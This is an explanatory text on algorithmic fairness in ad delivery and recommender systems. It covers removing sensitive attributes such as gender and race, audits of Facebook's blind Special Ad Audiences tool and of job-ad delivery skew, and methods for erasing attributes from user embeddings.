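The arithmetic is the same as in the third row of the coupon example, where gender offset an advantage that men had through another input. A company could partly correct this kind of error by setting a lower cutoff score for women, but it would need to know applicants' gender. A lower cutoff does not help when an input predicts well for one group and badly for another, because the model then ranks people wrongly within each group.

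Suppose 300 men and 100 women in the audience for a driving job ad read about cars. Only 2 per cent of these men would click on the ad, because many of them read for fun, compared with 10 per cent of the women. A model that doesn't use gender predicts the average for all 400 readers, which is (6 + 10) / 400, or 4 per cent. If the ad needs a predicted click rate of 5 per cent to win the auction, none of the readers see it. If the model used gender, the 100 women would see it.

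Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, make a general argument against blinding algorithms to race. A college that cares about fairness, they say, should still predict each applicant's performance as accurately as it can, using race if that helps. It should then apply its preference for fairness when it decides whom to admit, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups. However many students the college wants from each group, it will want the strongest candidates in that group, and better predictions help it find them. In their example using college admissions data, including race increased both equity and efficiency.

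The argument depends on the outcome being worth predicting. If a college's records undervalue black students' performance, a model that uses race will learn to undervalue it too. The argument also assumes that the decision-maker wants to be fair. A company that only wants clicks has no reason to apply the second step. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues consider private companies that may discriminate, and conclude that the best regulation would require them to disclose their algorithms but would not restrict how they train them. Disclosure is a demanding condition for advertising platforms, which do not even tell advertisers what they bid for each user.

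Including the attribute does not guarantee that a model will use it well, either. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) studied models that estimate how individuals respond to an intervention, as in the coupon example. It found that the estimates for a whole group could be systematically wrong even when group membership was one of the model's inputs. One reason is that many training methods simplify a model by dropping inputs that add little overall, and group membership may be among them.

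### When the majority decides for everyone

A system with few other inputs, however, cannot tell which users have unusual tastes. Rombach, Liberali and Li (2025), in *Ethical Bandits*, simulated this with data from Yahoo's front page, which had shown visitors randomly chosen news articles. They used one sensitive user characteristic to divide visitors into a majority (71 per cent), an intermediate group (16 per cent) and a minority (12 per cent). An algorithm then learned by trial and error which article to feature. One version kept separate click estimates for each group, and a blind version kept a single estimate per article.

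Under the blind version, the minority's score fell from 0.99 to 0.46, on a scale where 1 roughly means always seeing the group's favourite article. The majority's score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, and total clicks fell by about 10 per cent. The blind version had learned to feature what the majority liked, because the minority was too small to affect the average, even though its members clicked more often than anyone else.

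In a further simulation where all three groups liked the same articles, blinding did no harm. In another, where the groups were equal in size, it hurt a different group, the former majority, whose score dropped to 0.69. The former minority scored 1.00 because its frequent clicks now dominated the average.

The blind version in this study had no information about individual visitors, whereas most recommenders have some. A recommender could infer a minority user's tastes from a long viewing history without data on their group, so the study's figures are closer to a worst case, such as a new user with no history.

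### Removing the information as well as the field

To deal with proxies, a company might try to remove every trace of the attribute from what its model learns. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that this can create a new bias. They study models whose internal representation of people has the same distribution in every group. Such a model must satisfy demographic parity, because its decisions depend only on that representation. It must also make mistakes if the groups really differ in how often the outcome occurs.

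Suppose 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women are a good match for a job, and a platform shows the ad to 30 per cent of each. At least 10 per cent of all men are then a good match but don't see the ad, and at least 10 per cent of all women see it but aren't a good match. Choosing another rate for both groups can lower this minimum error for one group only by raising it for the other. As long as both groups see the ad at the same rate, their error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference between the shares of men and women who are a good match.

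Parikh and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On the Dutch dataset, one of five tabular benchmarks they used, removing the group information reduced the gap in how often the model made positive predictions from 30 percentage points to 1. But the gap in error rates grew from 5 points to 31, and the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The larger gap in error rates is a bias only if the recorded outcomes are correct. If past discrimination produced the difference between the groups in the records, some of the predictions counted as errors may be correct.

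### Which conditions predict which result

A company that has the attribute for at least some users can train a model with it and one without, and compare the audiences they select. Even before that comparison, the role the attribute plays in the full model indicates what removal is likely to do:

| Role of the attribute | Effect of removal on skew | Effect on relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The model hardly uses it | Little change | Little change |
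| The model relies on it but gains little accuracy, and proxies are weak | Large fall | Little change |
| It adds accuracy and favours the group already ahead; proxies are weak | Large fall | Large fall |
| The same, but proxies are strong | Partial fall | Smaller fall |
| It favours the group that the other inputs put behind | Rise | Fall |
| It changes what the other inputs mean | Either direction | Fall, usually worse for the smaller group |

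The gift-card and bank tests fit the second row, and the hiring example fits the fifth. An exception to the fifth row is that removing the attribute can reduce the skew if its effect is so large that it puts the other group well ahead.

Whether removing an attribute helps or harms a group also depends on who produced the training data. In Reid and O'Callaghan's data, including gender helped women because managers had recognised suitable women with less experience. Had managers rejected women with the same experience as the men they hired, the model's use of gender would have counted against women, and removing it would have helped them. The model without gender would probably still have scored lower on accuracy, because accuracy would have been measured by agreement with the managers' decisions.

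## What happened when Facebook took demographics out of ad targeting?

Companies rarely offer versions of the same system with and without a sensitive attribute, so outsiders can seldom compare the two. Facebook (now Meta) began offering both in 2019. To settle several discrimination lawsuits, it built a version of one of its targeting tools that ignored age, gender and other personal characteristics, and required advertisers to use it for housing, job and credit ads. The original remained available for most other ads, so researchers could put the same data into both and compare the results.

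### The 2019 settlement

The lawsuits were mainly about deliberate exclusion. *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, Zang's 2021 study in Technology Science, reports that ProPublica's reporters repeated their test in 2017. They bought housing ads that excluded Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high school children and people interested in wheelchair ramps, among others, and Facebook approved every ad within three minutes. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the company in March 2018. That September the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, a trade union and a law firm together filed charges against Facebook and ten employers over job ads aimed only at men.

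In a March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to set up a separate portal for housing, employment and credit ads, which introduced the limits on age, gender and location targeting described earlier. It also agreed to change Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes an advertiser's list of customers or staff (the source list) and builds an audience of similar users. In the United States, that audience contained at least 2.3 million people.

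For the three restricted categories, Facebook replaced this tool with Special Ad Audiences, which advertisers used in the same way. The new tool's algorithm ignored eight characteristics: age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school, interests and ZIP code (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019, *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*). This went beyond unawareness of age and gender, because the list also includes school, interests and ZIP code, which are obvious proxies for other attributes.

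### One source list, two tools

If the same source list produces different audiences in the two tools, the withheld characteristics are the likely reason. Sapiezynski and colleagues could not make this comparison with a job ad, because Facebook automatically detected job ads and blocked them from the ordinary tool. Between October and December 2019, they instead ran a plain ad for Google's search page, because that ad could use either tool.

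To test for gender, the researchers used New York's public voter records, which state each person's gender. They made seven source lists of 10,000 people, with the share of men ranging from zero to 100 per cent. Facebook tells advertisers the gender and age of the people who saw an ad, so they could compare the results directly.

With the all-women list, 96.1 per cent of the people who saw the ad through the ordinary tool were women, and 91.2 per cent through the blind one. With the all-men list, over 99 per cent were men through the ordinary tool and over 95 per cent through the blind one. Switching from the all-women list to the all-men list raised the share of men by about 95 percentage points with the ordinary tool and about 86 with the blind one. Withholding eight characteristics removed only about a tenth of the effect, a result similar to the earlier worked example, where five proxies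 preserved 88 per cent of the skew.

The results for age were similar. Six source lists, each drawn from a single age group, produced audiences of roughly the same age in both tools. The biggest change was for voters aged 65 and over, where the blind tool lowered the average age by about six years.

Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so Sapiezynski and colleagues estimated it from overlaps between lists. They made source lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. They also uploaded two reference lists, one of 900,000 other Black voters and one of 900,000 other white voters. Facebook's planning page estimates how many people an ad could reach in a day, and it lets advertisers exclude one audience from another. The paper gives an example of the calculation:

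- The white reference list reaches 81,000 users.
- An audience generated from white voters reaches 397,000.
- The same audience, excluding everyone on the white reference list, reaches 360,000.

The difference of 37,000 is the number of users in both, so the generated audience covers 37,000 / 81,000, or about 46 per cent, of the white users on the reference list. The researchers repeated this for each combination of audience and reference list. The last column below shows the larger coverage divided by the smaller.

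| Source list | Tool | Known Black users covered | Known white users covered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Ordinary | 61.0% | 16.0% | 3.8 |
| Black voters | Blind | 62.3% | 12.3% | 5.1 |
| White voters | Ordinary | 16.9% | 42.0% | 2.5 |
| White voters | Blind | 10.4% | 35.8% | 3.4 |

By this measure, the blind tool's audiences were more racially skewed than the ordinary tool's. When the researchers repeated the test with other random source lists, the increase in skew was small but statistically significant for Black voters, and there was no significant difference for white voters. One possible reason for the increase is that a tool that cannot match people on age or gender gives more weight to the remaining similarities, some of which correlate with race.

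The race test also differs from the gender test in what Facebook removed. Facebook asked users for their gender but not their race, so the change probably removed proxies for race, such as ZIP code, more than race itself. The remaining data was evidently enough to reproduce the pattern.

An audience generated from Democrats with the ordinary tool covered 51.6 per cent of known Democrats and 31.8 per cent of known Republicans. With the blind tool, it covered 42.2 and 25.8 per cent. The gap in percentage points narrowed, but Democrats were still about 1.6 times as likely as Republicans to be included.

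Sapiezynski and colleagues then imitated an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They generated 12 million possible Facebook staff email addresses, of which about 11,000 matched real accounts, and used those accounts as a source list for the blind tool. They made a second source list from random American phone numbers, and ran the same generic job ad to the audience the tool built from each list. Men made up 88 per cent of the people the ad reached in the audience based on Facebook staff, and 54 per cent in the audience based on random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second.

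Facebook reported that 63 per cent of its staff were men, so the ad's audience was considerably more male than the workforce it was supposed to resemble. The blind tool may not explain all of that difference, since the researchers measured who saw the ad, which Facebook's delivery system also affects. Sapiezynski and colleagues caution that other employers might get different results. They also acknowledge that their race estimates are suggestive rather than conclusive, because they cover only voters on the North Carolina reference lists, a small part of each audience. They attribute the results to the way a complex system behaves when a few of its inputs are removed, and do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool incorrectly.

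### A second test, in 2020 and 2021

Zang used the same overlap method in January 2020 and again a year later. The reference lists contained a million Black and a million white North Carolina voters, so an audience unrelated to race would overlap with the two about equally. For Asian voters, Zang used a smaller reference group that was one-third Asian. The table shows the source group's share of the overlap.

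| Source list | Share if unrelated to race | Ordinary tool, 2020 and 2021 | Blind tool, 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 50% | 83%, 89% | 83%, 76% |
| White voters | 50% | 73%, 71% | 83%, 81% |
| Asian voters | 33% | 51%, 68% | 44%, 36% |

The results for white voters agree with the earlier finding that the blind tool could be more skewed than the ordinary one. For Black voters, the blind tool was no better in 2020 but somewhat better in 2021. For Asian voters in 2021, it removed most of the skew. The results for Hispanic voters were erratic. One blind audience, based on people with typically Hispanic names, was 47 per cent Hispanic in 2020, and its equivalent a year later was 82 per cent. The expected share was 50 per cent. Facebook rounds its reach estimates to the nearest thousand, which makes the figures for smaller groups less reliable.

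Zang also made source lists of Black voters who had names common among Black Americans and lived in ZIP codes where most residents were Black. In 2020 this raised the Black share of the blind tool's overlap from 83 to 97 per cent, even though the tool ignored ZIP codes. Neighbours presumably have other things in common that the tool could use. Zang could not see which data Facebook relied on, but points out that racial groups tend to visit different websites and use different devices. Friendships may also reveal race, since on average 91 per cent of a white American's social network is white and 83 per cent of a Black American's is Black.

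### How neutral targeting leads to skewed delivery

A balanced target audience does not guarantee that a balanced group will see the ad. Sapiezynski and colleagues ran three job ads to the same blind audience, based on random users. Men made up 54 per cent of the people reached by a generic job ad, 66 per cent for an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence and 28 per cent for an ad for supermarket jobs. Because the target audience was the same, the difference arose in delivery.

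Ali and colleagues had already found this on a larger scale before the new rules took effect. They advertised 11 types of job, with five pictures for each, to the same audience at the same time, using the same bidding strategy. They selected white voters from some parts of North Carolina and Black voters from others, so they could tell the race of the people reached from Facebook's location reports.

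The audience for lumber job ads was over 90 per cent men and over 70 per cent white, while the audience for janitor ads was over 65 per cent women and over 75 per cent Black. In the most extreme cases, supermarket cashier ads reached an audience that was 85 per cent women, and taxi ads one that was 75 per cent Black. Audiences for housing ads ranged from 51 to over 72 per cent Black, depending on the property. Ali and colleagues do not claim that all lumberjack ads reach a similar audience.

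Other experiments in the paper indicate that the platform was responding mainly to the ads' pictures. With a blank image and no text, an ad for a bodybuilding site and one for a cosmetics site reached fairly similar audiences (48 and 40 per cent men). Adding a headline and text made little difference. Once the researchers added pictures, the bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75 per cent men on average and the cosmetics ad's was over 90 per cent women.

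The researchers then made pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When the ads targeted all US adults, the audience was still about 60 per cent men for invisible "masculine" pictures, compared with about 45 per cent for "feminine" ones. Users could not have reacted to differences they couldn't see, so software must have analysed the image files and predicted who would be interested. In another test, the researchers swapped the bodybuilding and cosmetics pictures after about six hours, and the gender balance of the two audiences reversed within an hour.

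These experiments show that restricting advertisers' targeting options does not remove a large source of skew, although, like the Domino's and Instacart test, they do not reveal what data Facebook's delivery models used. Ali and colleagues add that if advertisers respond to the restrictions by choosing broader audiences, the platform will have more control over who sees each ad.

### The cost of reaching women

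Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) offered a different explanation for skewed delivery, based on an ad for careers in science and technology. They wanted the ad to be gender-neutral, but more men than women saw it. They argued that other advertisers compete hard to reach young women, which raises the price of showing them ads, so an algorithm that minimises cost will show the ad to more men.

Suppose it costs $12 to show an ad to a thousand women and $8 to show it to a thousand men. With $20, the platform could reach about 1,670 women or 2,500 men, and if its only goal is to reach as many people as possible, it will choose the men. It can do this without using anyone's gender, by picking the users who are cheapest to reach. Removing gender targeting from job ads would not change these prices as long as companies selling shoes or cosmetics can still target women.

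Ali and colleagues found evidence for this mechanism by running identical ads with different daily budgets. Men made up over 55 per cent of the audience for ads with very low budgets, but under 45 per cent for ads with high budgets. An advertiser with a small budget probably loses more of the auctions for users who cost more to reach, and on Facebook those users were disproportionately women.

However, price cannot explain the differences between the job ads, which had the same budget and ran at the same time. If women cost more to reach, every ad should lean towards men, yet the lumber ads went mostly to men and the supermarket ads mostly to women. Facebook's predictions about who would want each job are a better explanation.

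### Separating qualifications from the platform's choices

A platform could argue that lumber ads go to men because more men are qualified for the work. United States law lets employers prefer people with genuine occupational qualifications, so skewed delivery is not necessarily unlawful. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* addresses this argument by comparing two ads for jobs that need similar qualifications at companies whose workforces differ. The Domino's and Instacart ads described earlier were one of three such pairs.

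Both ads in a pair had the same target audience and ran at the same time. If delivery depended only on who was qualified and who was online, women should make up the same share of the people who saw each ad. Both ads could reach 60 per cent men without any sign of bias if 60 per cent of the users online were men. The researchers therefore looked for a difference in the share of women between the two ads, and repeated each comparison with three different audiences.

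| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women | Skewed tests on Facebook | Skewed tests on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50%) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

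The researchers ran these ads in February 2021 and declared them as job ads, so the restrictions from the 2019 settlement applied. On Facebook, the skew matched the existing workforce every time. The one skewed result on LinkedIn was barely statistically significant. LinkedIn's better record is somewhat uncertain because LinkedIn withheld the location of 31 to 44 per cent of the people reached, and the researchers needed locations to infer gender.

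The advertiser's goal also contributed to the skew. For the ads in the table, the researchers asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps narrowed, but at least two of the three tests for each job still showed a significant skew.

This method controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women might be more willing to drive for Instacart than for Domino's, in which case a system that predicts clicks would show them the Instacart ad more often. The skew would then improve relevance, but it still wouldn't reflect a difference in qualifications.

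Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, applied the same idea to race. They paired ads for public colleges with ads for colleges run for profit. Black people make up 25 per cent of students at for-profit colleges in the United States and 14 per cent at public colleges. The researchers chose colleges that accepted roughly half of their applicants or more, to keep qualifications from affecting the comparison, and that offered online degrees, so that distance would matter less.

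Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $50, to a target audience of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters in North Carolina. As in the earlier study, location revealed race, and the researchers repeated each test with the locations swapped. They measured the difference between the two ads' shares of Black viewers:

D = Black share for the for-profit college − Black share for the public college

To check whether chance could explain the difference, they divided D by its standard error, which measures how much D would typically vary from sample to sample. They counted a result as significant if the ratio exceeded 1.64. For example, if 1,500 people saw each ad, and 52 per cent of one audience and 44 per cent of the other were Black, D would be 0.08 and its standard error about 0.018. The ratio would be about 4.4, so the difference would count as significant.

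When the ads used neutral pictures of a campus or logo, the for-profit college's ad went to a higher share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. The researchers then used ads in the colleges' own style, with a Black student's face for the for-profit college and a white student's for the public one. The differences grew and were significant for all three pairs. In one comparison between Strayer University and Colorado State University, the gap rose from 7 percentage points to 11.

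Imana and colleagues also tested three colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. An ad for one of them, DeVry University, reached an audience that was 52 per cent Black, against 44 per cent for Colorado State. The difference was significant for two of the three colleges. Seeing these ads more often could harm people, because students at for-profit colleges tend to earn less and default on more loans than comparable students elsewhere.

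Of these audits, this one comes closest to testing ad delivery by a system that has no data on users' race. Meta says it does not collect or infer race for identifiable individuals, yet its ad delivery still differed by race. But education ads were not among the restricted categories, so Meta may have used proxies for race in delivering them that it had removed from its models for job and housing ads.

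### Tests in Europe and elsewhere

In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness posted links to real job ads in the United Kingdom and let Facebook choose who saw them. Men made up 96 per cent of those shown the ad for mechanics and 75 per cent of those shown the ad for pilots. Women made up 95 per cent of those shown the ad for nursery nurses and 77 per cent of those shown the ad for psychologists.

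Global Witness repeated the exercise in 2023 in France, the Netherlands, Ireland, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Its report *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) says that the ads asked for clicks to a website and that the group targeted them only at adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. Across the six countries, according to the news site Ekklesia, 90.9 per cent of the people shown the mechanic ad were men and 78.6 per cent of those shown an ad for preschool teachers were women. In the Netherlands, 97 per cent of the people who saw an ad for a receptionist were women.

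The pattern varied by country. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quoting CNN, reports that only 39 per cent of the people shown the psychologist ad in India were women, and that the pilot ad in South Africa had a more balanced audience. This is what one would expect if Facebook's predictions depended partly on local behaviour.

Journalists who bought job ads in France, Germany, Poland, Switzerland and Spain found that Facebook showed childcare jobs almost exclusively to women and truck driving jobs almost exclusively to men. The skew was also visible on Google but possibly smaller, according to Journalismfund.eu's description of the project.

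These tests show how large the skew can be when an advertiser sets almost no limits, but they are weaker evidence of discrimination than the paired audits, because more men have the training that mechanics need and neither Global Witness nor the journalists controlled for this. A test of a few ads also doesn't show what happens to a typical employer's campaign. The law firm Gupta Wessler describes one example from an actual employer, in a complaint by the group Real Women in Trucking. Women made up 6 per cent of the people who saw one truck driver ad, but 54 per cent of users interested in job hunting. People aged 55 and over made up 11 per cent of those who saw the ad, against 28 per cent of those job hunters.

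### What Facebook said, and what the limits achieved

Before the settlement, Facebook argued in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues call this misleading because delivery depends so much on the platform. In 2021 Facebook told Global Witness that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most, and that it was reviewing the findings. In 2023 it replied that it did not let advertisers target job ads by gender. This did not address the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted its ads by gender. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

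The targeting limits worked better against the problem that had prompted the lawsuits. In the United States, an employer could no longer exclude women from a job ad's audience by changing a setting. In 2021, when the limits applied only in the United States and Canada, Global Witness submitted British job ads set to exclude women or people over 55. Facebook approved them, but the group withdrew them before anyone saw them.

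Under the limits, advertisers could still upload lists of people to target, as the researchers did in the job ad audits, so an employer could have uploaded a list of men.

Removing a named category could also leave advertisers with a more accurate one. In August 2020 Facebook withdrew the option to target ads at an "African American (US)" group, which it had inferred from people's behaviour. Zang found that this group had included 43 per cent of the Black voters in the North Carolina data and 39 per cent of the white ones, so it was a poor guide to race. An interest called "African-American Culture", which was still available in 2021 for ads outside the restricted categories, included 37 per cent of the Black voters but only 8 per cent of the white ones. Meta has since withdrawn options that refer to race or ethnicity from all ad targeting.

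In its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. Its 2026 rules keep the limits on gender and ZIP codes and bar lookalike audiences altogether in the restricted categories. Google announced similar limits in 2020 on the use of gender, age, parental status, marital status and ZIP code to target housing, employment and credit ads in the United States and Canada.

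## Can a sensitive attribute be erased from what a recommender has learned?

Facebook's blind tool ignored eight characteristics and still built heavily skewed audiences, because the remaining data contained much of the same information. A more ambitious approach is to erase the attribute from each user's embedding. If the embeddings contained no information about gender, a ranking calculated from them alone could not differ by gender. To test a method of erasure, researchers usually train a classifier on some users' embeddings, as an attacker might, and use it to predict the gender of the rest.

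### What an embedding reveals

*Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (Resheff, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) reports an early version of this attack on the MovieLens 1M film ratings. The recommender used no demographic data and gave each user an embedding of 50 numbers. The attacker used these embeddings to identify the correct gender for 77.8 per cent of users and the correct age group, out of seven, for 44.9 per cent. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right for 71.7 per cent of users on gender and 34.7 per cent on age.

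Later studies mostly report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of men and the share of women identified correctly. On this measure, always guessing "male" scores 50 per cent. Attackers in recent studies score between 70 and 79 per cent for gender on the same dataset.

Resheff and colleagues also argue that any useful recommender must leak in this way. Suppose it takes 1 bit of information to settle whether a user will like a film, and knowing the user's gender leaves 0.9 bits unsettled. If a recommender's predictions supply more than 0.9 bits, they must overlap with what gender reveals, because otherwise the two together would supply more than the 1 bit needed. But this condition is hard to meet, and the less an attribute affects taste, the closer to perfect the predictions must be before the proof applies. It may therefore still be possible to erase an attribute that only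 weakly affects taste with little loss of relevance.

### Training against a second network

The most common method is adversarial training, which adds a second network, the adversary, while the recommender is learning. Each round has three steps:

1. The program adjusts the embeddings so that the recommender ranks films the users watched above films they did not.
2. The adversary predicts each user's gender from the embedding, and the program adjusts the adversary to bring its predictions closer to the true answers.
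3. The program works out which change to the embeddings would help the adversary most, and makes the opposite change.

The third step is called gradient reversal. Because the adversary keeps learning, it can pick up traces of gender that earlier rounds missed. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *FedAU2*, write the joint objective in a form equivalent to this:

min over the recommender, max over the adversary: ranking loss − λ × adversary's loss

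A loss is a measure of error. The adversary is trained to lower its own loss, while the recommender is trained to lower its ranking loss and raise the adversary's loss. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much ranking accuracy can be given up to hide the attribute. Suppose a change to the embeddings would raise the ranking loss by 0.02 and the adversary's loss by 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the objective rises by 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015, so training avoids the change. With λ at 1, it falls by 0.03, so training makes the change.

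With embeddings of ten numbers and λ at 0.1, Resheff and colleagues reduced the attacker's accuracy to chance for both gender and age. The hit rate at 10 fell from 3.05 to 2.88 per cent, a relative drop of about 6 per cent. But a higher λ did not always hide more. With 50 numbers and λ at 1, the attacker identified gender for 86 per cent of users, more than before the treatment. Resheff and colleagues suspect that training had become unstable.

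Instability is still a problem in adversarial training. *FedAU2* deals with it by reversing the gradient only when the adversary correctly predicts a user's attribute, since a wrong prediction gives little indication of what to remove.

### Removing attributes after training

A company may want to remove an attribute from a recommender it has already built. *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from the more familiar problem of making a model forget particular training data. If gender was never in the data, there is no record of it to delete, and retraining on the same ratings would produce embeddings that still reveal it. Attribute unlearning methods therefore edit the embeddings after training.

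Editing is much faster than adversarial training. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, timed both on a large set of music-listening records. For one recommender, adversarial training took about 53 hours, while the faster of two editing methods took 49 seconds.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LEGO*, describe a way to remove several attributes at once. It first makes a separate copy of the embeddings for each attribute and edits that copy to reduce its mutual information with the attribute:

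I(U; A) = average of log [ p(u, a) / (p(u) × p(a)) ]

Here p(u, a) is the probability that an embedding u and an attribute value a occur together. If the two are unrelated, it equals p(u) × p(a), the logarithm is zero, and an attacker can do no better than guess. The program uses a neural network to estimate this quantity because it cannot calculate it exactly. To protect relevance, it also limits how far each copy can move from the original embeddings.

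LEGO then blends the copies into a single set of embeddings, adjusting only the weight each copy gets. If a user later asks the company to hide another attribute, the company only has to make one new copy and blend again.

Blending can bring back information that the first step removed, because the age-free copy may still contain gender. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for women and 0 for men. The gender-free copy sets it to 0.5 for everyone, but the age-free copy leaves it unchanged. An equal blend gives women 0.75 and men 0.25, which still separates them perfectly. Yu and colleagues choose the weights to limit this effect, and in one test it was small. Removing gender alone lowered the attacker's balanced accuracy from 71.3 to 51.2 per cent, and removing gender and occupation together lowered it only to 55.1 per cent.

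Both adversarial training and LEGO replace the embeddings for everyone. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) lists this as a drawback of the editing methods then available, because users make individual requests. In *Modular Debiasing of Latent User Representations in Prototype-based Recommender Systems*, Melchiorre, Masoudian and colleagues (2024) present a method that can be switched on or off for each user. Their recommender describes each user by their similarity to a few dozen prototype users, such as one who watches romances and one who watches science fiction. For each user and each attribute, the method learns a separate set of weights that multiply these similarities. The original similarities are kept, so a user could turn on the weights for gender and leave those for age off.

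On average, the weights for women reduced their similarity to prototypes who liked romance, drama and comedy, and increased their similarity to those who liked action and science fiction. The weights for men did the opposite. One woman's top ten lost *Clueless*, *Ever After* and *The Lion King*, among others, and gained *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *Terminator 2*. The method used her gender to decide which of her tastes to play down, rather than ignoring it.

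### What removal achieved and what it cost

The table gives results from the three recent studies. In each, the researchers trained a new attacker after removing the sensitive attribute. The first six rows are based on MovieLens 1M and the last two on music-listening records.

| Study | Attribute | Attacker before | Attacker after | Chance | Change in NDCG at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Gender | 71.3% | 51.2% | 50% | −2% |
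| Yu and colleagues | Gender, age and occupation (average) | 48.3% | 39.0% | 29.4% | −2% |
| *FedAU2* | Gender | 72.0% | 55.4% | 50% | −4% |
| *FedAU2* | Age (3 groups) | 61.8% | 33.5% | 33.3% | −4% |
| Melchiorre and colleagues, adversarial | Gender | 78.9% | 54.2% | 50% | −1% |
| Melchiorre and colleagues, adversarial | Age (7 groups) | 46.5% | 23.2% | 14.3% | −1% |
| Melchiorre and colleagues, adversarial | Age (4 groups), music | 58.1% | 39.0% | 25% | 0% |
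| Melchiorre and colleagues, distance penalty | Age (4 groups), music | 58.1% | 29.9% | 25% | −17% |

For a single attribute, these methods removed most of the information the attacker could use and usually lowered ranking accuracy by a few per cent. With three attributes, LEGO removed only about half of the attacker's advantage over chance.

The last two rows show that ranking accuracy can suffer more as removal becomes more complete. Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy, but the attacker could still infer age much better than chance. The distance penalty, which pushes the groups' embeddings towards the same distribution, hid age much better but reduced ranking accuracy by a sixth. Musical taste probably depends heavily on age, so only a little of the age information could be removed without making the rankings less accurate.

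Some comparisons between methods are less informative. Yu and colleagues report that an adversarial method reduced NDCG by an average of 30 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for LEGO. However, adversarial training reduced relevance far less in the other two studies, and in Yu and colleagues' own tests the reduction varied greatly between recommenders. They had also adapted the adversarial method to recommenders it was not designed for.

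A recommender may also contain little information about the attribute to remove. Yu and colleagues tested an anonymised attribute with eight values in data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Before any removal, the attacker scored only 13 to 15 per cent, while guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

### Whether another attacker can recover the attribute

An embedding can still contain information about gender after an attacker using one kind of classifier fails to recover it, because another kind may recover it easily.

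One of the editing methods in *Making Users Indistinguishable* (2023), U2U-R, pulls the embeddings of men and women towards each other. Afterwards, a neural network could hardly tell the two groups apart, but XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, identified gender almost perfectly. U2U-R had squeezed each gender into a very narrow range without quite merging the two. If every woman has the value 0.5001 and every man 0.5002, a neural network may miss the difference, but a decision tree can separate them with a single cut-off.

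In 2025, some of the same researchers repeated the experiments for the *Reproducibility Companion Paper*. The table shows how accurately the attackers inferred users' gender on MovieLens 1M when the recommender was LightGCN, which is widely used. The tests had roughly equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be about 50 per cent accurate.

| Method | Neural network, 2023 | Neural network, 2025 | Decision trees, 2025 | Change in NDCG at 10, 2025 |
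|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 70.8% | 72.3% | 68.3% | |
| U2U-R | 51.8% | 66.3% | 98.7% | −21% |
| Distance penalty after training (D2D-R) | 52.3% | 66.2% | 56.8% | −1% |
| Distance penalty during training | 47.4% | 43.0% | 44.6% | −2% |
| Adversarial training | 51.2% | 68.9% | 64.6% | 0% |

In 2023, adversarial training had apparently reduced the neural network's accuracy in predicting the sensitive attribute to chance. In the repeat, it removed very little of the information about the attribute, which probably explains why the recommendations did not become less relevant. The two papers split the data differently, but that alone seems unlikely to explain an 18-point gap. The result also depended on the recommender. With another model, adversarial training did work in 2025, lowering the neural network's accuracy from 75.7 to 53.0 per cent. On a smaller set of film ratings, it raised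 accuracy from 66.1 to 70.9 per cent.

An attacker who scores 43 per cent could reverse every guess and score 57, as with Weinsberg and colleagues' misleading film ratings, so a score below 50 per cent doesn't mean the removal was especially thorough. The low scores probably arise because the distance penalty makes men's and women's averages equal across all users. If the women whose gender the attacker knows are slightly above average on some number, the remaining women must be slightly below, so the attacker learns the pattern backwards.

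Yu and colleagues and *FedAU2* used only one kind of attacker, a small neural network, to test whether they had removed attributes from embeddings. Their results therefore show only the minimum that someone could recover. Resheff and colleagues tried several kinds, including decision trees, and none did noticeably better than guessing. But they measured plain accuracy, on which a classifier must beat 71.7 per cent to show any success, so they could have missed a modest leak.

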